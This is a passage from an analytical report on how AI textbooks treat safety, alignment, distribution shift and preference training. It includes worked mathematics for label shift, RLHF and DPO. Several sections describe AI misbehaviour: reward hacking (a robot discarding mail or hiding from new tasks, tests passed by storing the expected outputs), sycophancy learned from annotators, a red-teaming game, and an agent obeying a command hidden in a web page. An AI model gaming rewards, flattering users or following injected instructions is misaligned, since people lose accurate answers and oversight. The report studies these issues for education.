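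Nyrup suggests keeping the name "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treating the rest as a wider class of delegation problems. That would bring the term much closer to its ordinary meaning, but would leave open whether it covers failures of inner alignment. A model that learns the wrong goal from a correct loss function has no faulty proxy in its training objective, yet most people would call it misaligned.

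### Newer versions of the chapter

Prince keeps a free copy of the book online and corrects it, but the chapter has barely changed since 2023. In the August 2024 version, chapter 21 has the same sections and page numbers as the printed edition. The changes from the June 2023 draft are links to the two notebooks and small corrections, such as the full name of a conference. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are still the main examples of opaque systems.

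The catalogue record udlbook (2026), *udlbook/udlbook*, lists a later release, dated 9 February 2026, as "Chapters 1-21", so Prince hasn't added a chapter on safety, though he may have edited existing chapters. He has said he plans a second edition and has invited readers with strong opinions about its topics to contact him.

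## Murphy's machine learning books: safety topics spread over technical chapters

Prince gave ethics its own chapter. Kevin Murphy has written more pages than Prince on how models fail, but none of his books has a chapter called "safety" or "ethics". He puts the material next to the methods it concerns. Most of it is about reliability, and he added nearly all of it after 2012.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

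Murphy's *Machine Learning* (2012) has a short passage on domain adaptation, the adjustment of a model trained on one source of data so that it works on another. The book has no chapter on distribution shift, robustness or safety.

The 2022 and 2023 volumes began as a second edition of that book. Murphy (2021) explains in the preface that the draft had reached about 1,600 pages and that MIT Press told him to split it. The basic methods went into the 2022 volume and most of the material on failure into the 2023 one.

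| Topic | 2022 volume | 2023 volume |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | domain adaptation, p. 631 | chapter 19, from p. 727 |
| Inputs unlike the training data | open set recognition, p. 544 | p. 733 |
| Calibration | no heading | p. 572 |
| Adversarial examples | no heading | end of chapter 19 |
| Interpretability | tree-based models only, p. 614 | a whole chapter |
| Fairness | no heading | case study on university admissions, p. 611 |
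| Alignment | "Caveats", p. 28 | no heading |

The page numbers for the 2022 book come from Murphy's August 2021 draft, and those for the 2023 book come from a copy of Murphy's contents list. In the early chapters, the 2023 numbers are two pages higher than in the publisher's listing, so they may be slightly off for a printed copy.

By the counting rules used for the other books, the 2022 volume has at most five pages dedicated to safety topics out of 766, or 0.7 per cent. Two headings containing the word "robust" don't count because they cover regression methods that tolerate outliers. The 2023 volume has roughly 27 pages on distribution shift, calibration and related guarantees, or about 2 per cent of its 1,360 printed pages. This count excludes adversarial examples and interpretability.

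The people Murphy thanks for helping to write sections and chapters of the 2023 volume include Justin Gilmer, who has studied adversarial examples, and Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez, who work on interpretability. A single closing chapter on safety would have been harder to divide among specialists.

### One page of caveats

In the 2022 volume, Murphy discusses alignment only on the last page of chapter 1, under the heading "Caveats". He writes that it can be hard to design a loss function that captures all our preferences, and that a machine may optimise the function it has while violating constraints its designers forgot. He calls this reward hacking and treats it as part of a larger "alignment problem".

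He then mentions Russell's proposal that machines should infer the reward from human behaviour, but cautions that copying past behaviour too closely may be undesirable and that the available data may be biased. He also describes an alternative, "augmented intelligence", in which developers build tools to help people, who still make the decisions. But he concedes that as such tools get more powerful, they may do more on their own.

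This page is good because Murphy states the problem in his own words at the start of the book and connects it to the loss functions that students minimise over the next 700 pages. But a reader scanning the contents for alignment would not stop at "Caveats", and chapter 1 has no exercises, so students never have to use the idea.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. For example, of the patients it gives an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, 80 per cent should have it. Murphy covers calibration in the 2023 volume's chapter on evaluating predictions, followed by conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one.

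Suppose a developer wants the set to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. They run the model on 99 new examples and give each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For the next example, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If this example comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so that answer has at least a 90 per cent chance of being in the set.

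The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will need large prediction sets. It no longer holds if the distribution of examples changes. The same is true of calibration, which is a property of a model on a particular population.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

Let *x* be what the model sees, such as a patient's symptoms, and *y* the correct label, such as whether the patient has the disease. There are two ways to break up their joint distribution:

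*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*)

Murphy distinguishes four main types of shift, according to which of these factors changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | *p*(*x*) | *p*(*y* given *x*) | The patients are older, but age and symptoms predict the disease as before |
| Concept | *p*(*y* given *x*) | *p*(*x*) | Doctors adopt a new definition of the disease |
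| Label | *p*(*y*) | *p*(*x* given *y*) | The disease is rarer but has the same symptoms |
| Manifestation | *p*(*x* given *y*) | *p*(*y*) | A new variant is just as common but has different symptoms |

The names are a little misleading because other things change as well. For example, when a disease becomes rarer, a patient with any given symptom is less likely to have it, so *p*(*y* | *x*) also falls. The third column is the useful one because it lists what stays the same, which a developer can reuse.

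Developers often can't tell from data alone which factor is stable, so they have to think about causes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from another textbook, Dive into Deep Learning, explains that label shift is a natural assumption in diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. If fewer people catch the disease, those who do should still have the same symptoms.

### A worked example of label shift

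Suppose a model predicts whether someone has a disease from one finding on a scan. The finding appears in 36 per cent of people with the disease and 1 per cent of people without it. The developers train the model at a hospital where 10 per cent of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, 36 of the 100 sick ones and 9 of the 900 healthy ones have the finding. The model therefore gives anyone with the finding a 36/45, or 80 per cent, probability of having the disease, and it is perfectly calibrated for that hospital's patients.

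A screening clinic then uses the model on the general public, where the prevalence is 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 people, 36 of the 100 sick ones and 99 of the 9,900 healthy ones have the finding. The probability that someone with the finding is sick is now 36/135, or about 27 per cent, but the model still gives 80 per cent.

The clinic can correct this without retraining anything. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease are the prior odds times the strength of the evidence. The evidence is as strong as before, so only the prior odds need replacing. With π for the old prevalence and π′ for the new one:

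new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Here the correction factor is (1/99)/(1/9), or 1/11. A probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4. Multiplying by the correction factor gives odds of 4/11, which is a probability of 4/15, or about 27 per cent.

| Model's probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 99% | 90% |

A clinic that treats everyone whose risk is above 50 per cent should treat only patients to whom the uncorrected model gives more than about 92 per cent. The correction never changes the order of the patients, so a test that checks only whether the model ranks sick people above healthy ones will not reveal the problem.

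A clinic that doesn't know its own prevalence can work it out from how often the finding turns up, without diagnosing anyone first. In the example, the finding turns up 135 times in 10,000, or 1.35 per cent, and solving 0.36π′ + 0.01(1 − π′) = 0.0135 gives a prevalence of π′ = 0.01.

This all assumes that sick people look the same in both places, which is doubtful because screening tends to catch earlier and milder cases. If only 18 per cent of the clinic's sick patients have the finding, the right probability is 18/117, or 15 per cent, and even correcting with the true prevalence gives nearly twice that.

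### When importance weighting fails

The other standard remedy is to retrain the model on the old data, giving more weight to examples that are more common in the new setting. If *p* is the training distribution and *q* the one the model meets in use, then for any loss *L*

E_*q*[*L*] = E_*p*[*w*(*x*, *y*) *L*], where *w*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*, *y*)

The University of Pennsylvania course lecture *Distribution Shift* (2024) shows that the weight simplifies to *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) under covariate shift because the other factor cancels. Under label shift, the weight is *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*), so each sick patient in the example would get a weight of 0.1 and each healthy one a weight of 1.1.

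The formula is exact, but it can fail in practice for several reasons.

- **The training data has gaps.** If the hospital treated only adults and the clinic also sees children, no weight can help, because there are no children to give a weight to.
- **A few examples carry most of the weight.** Suppose 10 of 1,000 training patients are over 80, but half of the new patients are. Each older patient gets a weight of 50 and each younger one about 0.5. By the usual formula, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the data is now worth only about 40 equally weighted patients.
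- **The developer assumes the wrong kind of shift.** Weights for covariate shift take *p*(*y* | *x*) as fixed. In the screening example they would leave the answer at 80 per cent, however carefully the developer calculated them.
- **The weights are themselves estimates.** Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, lists seven ways to estimate the ratio for covariate shift. With images or long records as inputs, the estimate can be very poor.
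- **The model fits everything.** A large network may bring the loss on every training example close to zero. Multiplying those losses by different weights then changes very little.

### Detecting a shift

Murphy covers methods for detecting distribution shift, including tests that compare two groups of inputs and out-of-distribution detection, which checks a single input. He also covers selective prediction, which lets a model decline to answer, like the reject option in Goodfellow's and Bishop's books.

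An obvious but unreliable way to judge a single input is to train a model of the data's probability density and reject the input if its density is low. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles.

Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss the problem at the screening clinic, because every patient there looks like someone the hospital could have treated. Comparing the two groups would reveal it, since the finding appears in 4.5 per cent of the hospital's patients and 1.35 per cent of the clinic's. Neither test would detect a pure concept shift, such as doctors redefining the disease, because the scans would not change. Only new diagnoses can show that the old answers are wrong.

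### A text that Murphy revises online

Murphy (2024) expanded two chapters of the 2023 volume into a free text, *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, and has kept revising it. Comparing the December 2024 and December 2025 versions shows how the safety material moved.

In 2024, Murphy's paragraph on reward hacking was in chapter 5, "Other topics in RL". By the end of 2025 he had moved it to chapter 1, on about page 27 of 199, and hardly changed the text. In its example, a user rewards an agent for making paper clips, and the best possible agent turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because the user forgot to rule out things like killing people. Murphy takes the example from Nick Bostrom and refers readers to assistance games as a potential solution.

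The material on language models grew from a few pages into a chapter. It covers RLHF, a variant in which another model supplies the preferences, and rewards that a program can check. The heading "Assistance game" became "Alignment and the assistance game", and the section now takes up about a page. Like Sutton and Barto, Murphy uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. He adds one about an Indian town where the government paid for every cobra head, so people bred cobras. In the notation used earlier, the breeders raised *R*, the number of heads, without raising *U*, the town's safety from snakes.

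Revising online let Murphy correct a mistake in the 2024 version, which credited a 2022 paper with introducing RLHF, although Christiano and colleagues had published the method five years earlier. Murphy removed this claim from the later version, but he also removed a useful warning that an agent may hack its reward "even if the reward has been learned using lots of RLHF data". A student could now conclude that reward hacking is mainly a problem with hand-written rewards.

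Several pages earlier, Murphy writes that training a language model can "overfit to the reward function", and that developers therefore usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This is a partial defence against reward hacking, though he doesn't call it that. When he explains rewards based on unit tests, he also doesn't warn that a program could pass the tests by storing the expected outputs.

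Murphy presents another piece of safety research as an application of game theory. One language model, the attacker, writes prompts to provoke harmful answers, and another, the defender, writes replies. A fixed reward model scores each reply between −1 and 1, with positive scores for safe ones. The attacker is trained to lower the score and the defender to raise it. At equilibrium, Murphy reports, the defender's reply to any prompt the attacker uses scores at least zero, "meaning that the response is safe". This result requires that a safe reply, such as a refusal, exist for every prompt. "Safe" here also means safe according to the reward model, which may be wrong, and training may never reach the equilibrium.

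Murphy calls assistance games a "clever solution to this fundamental problem", but he doesn't mention that a machine can become certain of the wrong preferences if its initial beliefs exclude the right ones. He covers the wider risks of advanced AI in a single sentence with a reference.

### Whether scattering helps or hides the material

The case for Murphy's approach is strongest for distribution shift. A student who has just learned to minimise average loss is best placed to see what goes wrong when a model is trained on one group of patients and used on a different one, and already has the mathematics to address it. An instructor who teaches model evaluation is also likely to come across calibration and would have to choose to skip it, whereas an ethics chapter at the end of a book can be dropped simply because the term is too short.

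Students can miss the safety material in Murphy's books too, though. When Murphy split the book, nearly all the reliability material went into the advanced volume, where chapter 19 starts after more than 700 pages. A student whose only course uses the 2022 volume gets a page of caveats and a few pages on unfamiliar data.

The lack of a heading affects what students think the mathematics is for more than it affects the mathematics itself. The University of Pennsylvania lecture teaches the same weights as Murphy, but in a course called "Trustworthy Machine Learning", so its students know they are learning about a way that systems can fail people. Dive into Deep Learning makes a similar connection within a technical chapter, telling readers that some problems with shift have simple fixes while others raise difficult questions about the ethical use of algorithms.

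Spreading safety topics across chapters weakens the coverage of alignment more than that of reliability. Calibration belongs with prediction and importance weights belong with loss functions, but a badly chosen objective can spoil any method in the book, so it has no natural chapter. In Murphy's overview, the paper clip example, the penalty for straying from the original model and the red-teaming game all concern objectives that miss the intended goal, but students have to make the connection themselves. A 2026 course at the University of Illinois makes the connection clear by covering reward hacking, "AI that lies and cheats" and mathematical models of reward hacking in one lecture.

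Murphy could get most of the benefit of both approaches by adding cross-references. The paragraph on paper clips in chapter 1 of the overview and the alignment section already refer to each other. Similar references from the passages on the overfitting penalty and the unit tests would take two lines, and he could add them without waiting for a new edition because he revises the text online.

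## Poole and Mackworth, and Jurafsky and Martin: two texts whose revisions can be read online

Readers can compare versions of two other textbooks online, as they can with Murphy's overview. David Poole and Alan Mackworth have put all three editions of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* on the web, and Dan Jurafsky and James Martin publish dated drafts of the third edition of *Speech and Language Processing*. Neither book discussed value alignment at first. Both later added it, but Poole and Mackworth used the word "alignment" for an unsolved problem, while Jurafsky and Martin used it mainly for a stage in training a language model.

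### Poole and Mackworth, 2010 to 2023

In 2010, Poole and Mackworth covered the effects of AI in one section of their last chapter, *Social and Ethical Consequences*. Most of it is about self-driving cars, robot companions and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. They point out that Asimov's plots come mainly from conflicts between what people intend a robot to do and what it does. This is close to the value alignment problem, but the section doesn't apply it to the agents the book teaches students to build.

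The 2017 version of *Social and Ethical Consequences* keeps most of this text, and the 2023 version keeps parts of it. Some of the changes are only a few words long.

| | 2010 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Section 15.2 | Section 16.2 | Chapter 18, and a section in every chapter |
| Unanticipated actions beyond human control | Agents "could" take them | Agents "could" take them | Agents "can" take them |
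| Automated warfare | Still science fiction | Becoming a reality | Weapons may make life-or-death decisions without meaningful oversight |
| Teaching machines human values | Not covered | Inverse reinforcement learning | RLHF |
| Machines that build better machines | Not covered | "Not implausible" | "Some believe" it may happen |

In 2017 Poole and Mackworth wrote that many concerns about AI safety are ultimately about trust. They suggested giving agents only partial autonomy until the agents have proved reliable, or using inverse reinforcement learning to learn users' values and align agents with them.

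They also argued that the singularity, the point at which computers no longer need people to create more powerful computers, is "not implausible". One of their reasons is that robots already manufacture machines in some factories. This is weak evidence, since people still design those machines. Their other, more original reason is that a corporation with computers is more intelligent than any single computer, so corporations may reach the singularity first and act with no effective human oversight.

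For the 2023 edition, Poole and Mackworth wrote a new chapter on social impact and added a social impact section to every chapter. The new chapter is in the last part of the main text, "The Big Picture". In section 18.3, *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*, they introduce Nick Bostrom's machine that uses up every resource to make paperclips, and name the underlying concern "the alignment problem". But they now describe such concerns without endorsing them. They write that "some believe" in a singularity, and call the paperclip story a "seemingly absurd thought experiment" that "purports to show" a danger. In 2020, by contrast, Russell and Norvig began to make the argument about fixed objectives themselves.

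Poole and Mackworth also describe the paperclip machine as lacking common sense, which is misleading, because knowing what people want wouldn't change its goal.

Poole and Mackworth improved another passage by making it more specific. In 2010 and 2017 they complained that discussions of robot ethics presuppose technical abilities that nobody has yet. In the 2023 section *Ethics*, they specify the abilities needed to impose safety requirements on AI systems and verify that the systems meet them. Poole and Mackworth (2023) are blunter in their lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 18.5*, where they ask whether we can trust AI systems and answer "Not now."

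### Accidents in the reinforcement learning chapter

The most useful addition for students is about a page long and comes at the end of the chapter on reinforcement learning. In section 13.10, *Social Impact*, Poole and Mackworth go through the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, mostly with their delivery robot:

- **Side effects.** A robot told to be as quick as possible may spill coffee on the carpet or run over a cat. Nobody can list everything it should avoid.
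- **Reward hacking.** The robot could throw the mail away so that none is left undelivered, or hide so that nobody can give it new tasks.
- **Oversight.** People can correct a robot when it does something unintended, but they can't evaluate it all day.
- **Exploration.** A robot that is still learning to deliver coffee might try throwing it.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot should cope with changes in its surroundings or adapt to them quickly.

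In the mail example, suppose the robot has ten letters and loses a point per minute for each one still undelivered. If it delivers a letter every two minutes, its total is −(2 + 4 + … + 20), or −110. If it throws away all ten in the first minute, and the program stops counting them, its total is −10.

Poole and Mackworth don't do this calculation, and their section offers no remedy for reward hacking. But as with Murphy's technical chapters, a student reads it just after learning how to maximise a reward. The section also has its own heading, although "Social Impact" is vague, while much of Murphy's material on objectives has no heading of its own.

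Poole and Mackworth are also more critical of systems that maximise clicks than Goodfellow and colleagues or Sutton and Barto are. In the opening of chapter 18, *The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, they write that social media platforms maximise engagement to sell advertising, and that this often leads to polarisation. In chapter 1, they note that an agent's inputs include goals and preferences, but that it isn't clear whose these are or should be.

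Poole and Mackworth say only that RLHF is one proposed way to incorporate human values and that ChatGPT uses it. Jurafsky and Martin explain how RLHF works.

### How alignment entered Jurafsky and Martin's drafts

None of the 25 chapters in the second edition of *Speech and Language Processing* (2008) is about harms. In that edition, "alignment" is a term from translation.

The third-edition drafts covered harms before they covered alignment. By the end of 2020 they had a short section on avoiding harms in text classification. But the chapters that Jurafsky and Martin listed in August 2020 as in progress were on transformers, translation and speech recognition, with none on harms or alignment. The main news they announced with their December 2021 draft was a chapter on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. OpenAI published InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in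 early 2022, and by August 2024 the draft had a chapter with "Model Alignment" in its title.

In the August 2025 draft, Jurafsky and Martin explain the mathematics of preference training in some detail, but the chapter has gaps. They wrote "coming soon" under the heading for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used for this training. The section headed "Limitations of Preference-Based Learning" is empty, so students could not learn from the chapter where the method falls short.

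Jurafsky and Martin added an introductory chapter in August 2026. Section 1.10, "Safety and Alignment", is at most three pages long and mostly covers harms from present uses, such as emotional dependence, discrimination and fraud. They give existential risk one sentence, writing that sufficiently advanced models may pursue goals of their own that conflict with human interests. They state this as their own view but give no argument for it. The emphasis has also changed since the 2025 chapter, which opened with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and then assured readers that language models don't have intentionality.

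These revisions make the book hard to assign. The University of Edinburgh's *ANLP* reading list refers students to the complete August 2024 draft because the separate chapters online can change without warning.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Jurafsky and Martin start with the problems of a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further, first with instruction tuning, which uses examples of instructions with good responses, and then with preference training, in which people compare two replies to the same prompt.

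One of the book's examples is the question "What is malaria?" The annotator chose a reply that quotes a health agency's definition over the reply "I don't know what malaria is."

The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each reply *o* to a prompt *x* has a score *r*(*x*, *o*), and that the probability of someone preferring reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

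P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is one half. If A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5, the difference is 2 and we expect people to choose A about 88 per cent of the time. This is the noisily rational model from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to two options.

Nobody knows the scores, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to produce them. It usually starts as a copy of a language model, with the part that predicts words replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its loss for each comparison is

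−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13. If the reward model swapped the two scores, it would give the annotator's choice a probability of 12 per cent, and the loss would be 2.13. Training then raises A's score relative to B's.

### The penalty for drifting

The developers then train the language model to write replies that score well. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model trained on the score alone will typically forget what it learned in pretraining, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π(*o* | *x*) be the probability that the new model gives reply *o* to prompt *x*, and π₀ the same for the original. The aim is to maximise

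E[*r*(*x*, *o*)] − β E[log(π(*o* | *x*) / π₀(*o* | *x*))]

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models differ, and β sets its weight. One equation in the August 2025 draft leaves out the logarithm, though the sentence before it is correct. For the 2026 release, Jurafsky and Martin had the AI model Claude Opus 5 look for bugs in the first eight chapters, and they report that it found many.

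To see what the penalty does, suppose A and B are the only possible replies, the original model gives A 20 per cent of the time, and β = 1.

| New model gives A | Average score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (unchanged) | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 65% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.61 | −0.11 |

The best policy gives A about 65 per cent of the time. In general, it multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here that raises the odds of A from 1:4 to *e*²:4, or about 1.85:1.

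The penalty also limits reward hacking, because odd replies that the reward model overrates tend to be ones the original model would almost never write. But this protection depends on β. With β = 0.1 and the same scores, the best model would give A practically every time. The penalty also preserves the original model's undesirable behavior along with its knowledge.

### Direct preference optimisation

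Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. It works backwards from the formula for the best policy. If that policy is the original one multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled, then

*r*(*x*, *o*) = β log(π(*o* | *x*) / π₀(*o* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is the rescaling factor. Calculating it would mean adding up over every possible reply, which is hopeless. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for both replies, so it cancels. The loss becomes

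−log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

The developers can now train the language model directly on the comparisons. In the malaria example, A rose from 20 to 65 per cent, and log(0.65/0.2) is 1.18. B fell from 80 to 35 per cent, and log(0.35/0.8) is −0.83. With β = 1 the difference is about 2, the same gap as in the reward model.

Jurafsky and Martin list DPO's practical advantages over PPO. During training, DPO needs two language models in memory instead of four, and it doesn't have to generate new replies.

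They don't discuss a weakness that follows from their equations. If 88 per cent of annotators choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is 2. If all of them choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β, so training keeps pushing B's probability towards zero. Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, and training treats it as certain. In practice the drift is finite, but partly because developers stop after a limited amount of training and one network has to fit many pairs at once, not just because of the penalty.

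### Two meanings of "alignment"

The 2025 chapter calls instruction tuning and preference training "model alignment" and describes a base model as one that "hasn't yet been aligned". In this usage, "aligned" means that developers have given a model this training, whether or not the training worked. University courses have picked up the usage. Bunescu's slides for a language processing course, *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent*, label the output of the last training stage the "Aligned Model".

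For Russell and Norvig, alignment is a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) uses the term similarly broadly, for a moral challenge that extends from fairer algorithms to AI safety. A model can be "aligned" in the sense that it has gone through a training procedure, yet be badly misaligned in this broader sense. A student who knows only the procedural sense may take "aligned model" as a statement about safety.

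Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 chapter uses "alignment" for both a goal and a training stage. Section 1.10 defines it as the goal of getting models to avoid harms by acting in line with human needs and values. The section calls this "a very underspecified concept", asks whose values count and what happens when values conflict, and says that current models still cause many harms that nobody knows how to mitigate. Yet section 1.6 still presents "preference alignment" as the third of four training stages, and a diagram there labels the finished product "Final Aligned LLM".

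The fourth stage makes the label odder because it uses rewards that a program can check and involves no human preferences. For some tasks, the program checks only the form of the reply. In one of the book's examples, the prompt asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda and requires the exact phrase "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe". Any of the three earns the reward. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the check ignores whether the response is correct, but they don't connect this with reward misspecification.

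RLHF overlaps with Russell and Norvig's proposal, since the machine learns what people want from their choices. But the usual version still follows the standard model, with a learned objective in place of a handwritten one. The reward model gives each reply a single score, with no measure of uncertainty, and the language model is trained to produce replies that score highly.

### What preference training does not secure

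If annotators split 60 to 40 between two replies, the score difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The annotators may all have been nearly indifferent, they may have come from two groups with opposite values, or 60 per cent of them may have shared a misconception and chosen the reply that agreed with it. The reward model learns the same difference in each case, and in the last case it learns to reward a false answer.

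This is one way that preference training can produce sycophancy, in which a model flatters people or agrees with their mistakes. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, whose 2024 paper Jurafsky and Martin cite, found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Jurafsky and Martin also report a 2026 experiment by Myra Cheng, Jurafsky and others in which a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to accept responsibility for things they had done wrong and more convinced that they were right.

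The training data can be poor in more obvious ways. In another of the book's examples, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected reply is "Yes." The chosen reply is that in the United States all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies. Jurafsky and Martin acknowledge that the chosen reply is false, but say that such data still seems to help as long as the chosen reply is better than the rejected one. That may be true on average, but this pair trains the model to prefer a longer and more detailed falsehood. For one widely used dataset, the developers had GPT-4 rank the replies instead of a person.

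Berkeley CS 288's lecture slides *Posttraining* (2026) summarise the initial results for InstructGPT, which were mixed. People preferred the replies of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without that training. The method also improved truthfulness, but it reduced toxic output only slightly and did not reduce measured bias. Models have changed a great deal since 2022, so these results don't describe current ones, but they show that people can strongly prefer a model's replies even when a harm that the comparisons didn't target is unchanged.

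Safety training can work well on the harms it targets. Jurafsky and Martin describe a study by Federico Bianchi, Jurafsky and others in which adding 500 examples of safe responses to a large instruction-tuning dataset substantially reduced a model's harmful output. Most of the harms listed in the 2026 chapter are harder to put into such examples. An annotator comparing two replies can't see that a teenager is losing sleep over a chatbot, or that a user is getting worse at a task because a model keeps doing it for them.

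People can measure some of these failures without access to a model's weights, and the 2026 chapter has an exercise on one of them. Students ask a model a question, confidently tell it the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and see whether it changes its answer. Then they design a way to measure how often this happens.

Jurafsky and Martin warn that many of these problems get worse when a language model can take actions, such as emptying a bank account because of a command hidden in a web page. Their table of contents lists a chapter on such agents, marked "not written yet" in August 2026.

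## What reaches students: adoption, chapter choice and curriculum rules

Instructors choose a course's textbook, the edition and the chapters students have to read. Any of these choices can leave out safety material. It is fairly easy to find out which book a course lists, but much harder to find out what its students read.

### How many courses use the books

In October 2013, MIRI reported that 1,200 universities used Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* and that it was the 22nd most-cited publication in computer science. At that time, nearly all the book's safety material was at the back. These figures don't show how many courses have since moved to the fourth edition. Five Books, a recommendations site, reports that Open Syllabus ranks the book among the top AI textbooks, but gives no rank or date.

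Even an exact rank would be hard to interpret. Open Syllabus has 21 million syllabi from 140 countries, but estimates that it covers only about 6 per cent of recent US courses. Only about half of its syllabi include assigned readings, and it cannot link a syllabus to the number of students in the class. A seminar of 12 students that spends two weeks on the ethics chapter and an online course of 5,000 students that lists the book as optional would each add one to the book's count.

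Textbooks are the main force that standardises classes, according to Joe Karaganis of Open Syllabus in EdSurge's *Diving Deeper Into What 6 Million Syllabi Say About Higher Education* (2019). Instructors are slow to change books. Open Syllabus describes textbook use as "sticky", and the leading free computer science titles in its data are more than a decade old. A topic that Russell and Norvig move to chapter 1 can therefore reach many courses, while a new book with better safety coverage may need years to find readers.

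### Which chapters students are asked to read

Sutton and Barto recommend a one-semester core that ends on page 256, more than 200 pages before their section on designing rewards. They recommend covering all the chapters only in a two-semester course. For broader courses on AI or machine learning, they suggest a shorter route through chapter 1, the first four sections of chapter 2, chapter 3, and then a selection from the rest.

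All of these routes include chapter 3, so students on any of them get the warning against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces. They reach chapter 17, which has nearly all the dedicated safety pages, only if there is a second semester or the instructor is interested in it. If Sutton and Barto wanted more students to read about reward design, moving a page of it to an earlier chapter would probably help more than adding ten pages at the end.

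Russell and Norvig's book is too long for one course. In 2009 they estimated a week of lectures for each chapter, and at that pace the 28 chapters of the fourth edition's US printing would fill two 14-week semesters. The instructor of Vanderbilt University's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* tells students that the book covers far more than the class can in a semester. Chapter 1 is a natural place to start, but instructors have to weigh chapter 27, on ethics and safety, against vision, robotics and the other topics the class hasn't reached.

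Public course pages show how differently instructors use the book:

- **New Jersey Institute of Technology.** For consecutive lectures on neural networks, Monogioudis (2025), in *CS 370*, assigns chapter 21 and part of chapter 25 of Russell and Norvig, along with chapters 6, 9 and 10 of Goodfellow's *Deep Learning*. These lectures skip Goodfellow's chapter 7, which has the material on adversarial examples.
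- **Texas A&M.** A course at Texas A&M University uses the fourth edition and expects students to "discern sensationalism from science" about AI's possible impact on society. Exams and a communication project assess this, and the project is worth 15 per cent of the grade.
- **Oregon State.** Oregon State University's *AI 100, AI for Everyone, Winter 2026* (2026) lists the book as optional, because the instructors' own notes are enough for the course.
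- **Longwood.** Longwood University regularly assigns readings from the book, but in the third edition. Chapter 1 of that edition mentions Friendly AI only in passing, without the fourth edition's argument about fixed objectives.

Four courses are not a representative sample, and these details don't show whether students read the ethics chapter. Monogioudis could assign it in another week, and students at Texas A&M could meet the requirement by reading chapter 27 or something else. The wording of that requirement might lead students to examine the argument about fixed objectives carefully, or to dismiss anything about losing control of machines as sensationalism.

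### How introductions present machine learning

Students are more likely to read the start of a book than the end, so introductions are worth studying separately. In *Analysis of Motivations in Machine Learning Textbooks*, Malik, Richardson and colleagues (2026) examined the introductions of ten free textbooks published between 1997 and 2025. They found the books through a Google search and kept only those that cover regression, a basic method for predicting numbers.

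A machine learning educator and a research assistant each coded the introductions of two books, marking every passage that gave readers a reason to learn the subject. They discussed their disagreements, settled on 14 codes, and applied these to the other eight books. They then divided the counts by the length of each introduction. Averaging their figures across the ten books gives these results for some of the codes:

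| Code | Books with at least one instance | Average per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning topics | 10 | 5.1 |
| Current successes | 10 | 2.8 |
| Applications | 8 | 1.9 |
| Field-wide problems | 9 | 1.1 |
| Future trends | 6 | 0.6 |
| Limitations | 3 | 0.2 |

The three books that mention limitations date from 2016, 2023 and 2025. Malik and colleagues suggest that this may reflect greater awareness of what machine learning can't do. Ten books are weak evidence of a trend, especially as the 2023 book has only 0.1 instances per 1,000 words. A "limitation" also need not be a warning, since in their main example a textbook criticises older systems built on hand-written knowledge, which gives students a reason to learn the newer methods in the book.

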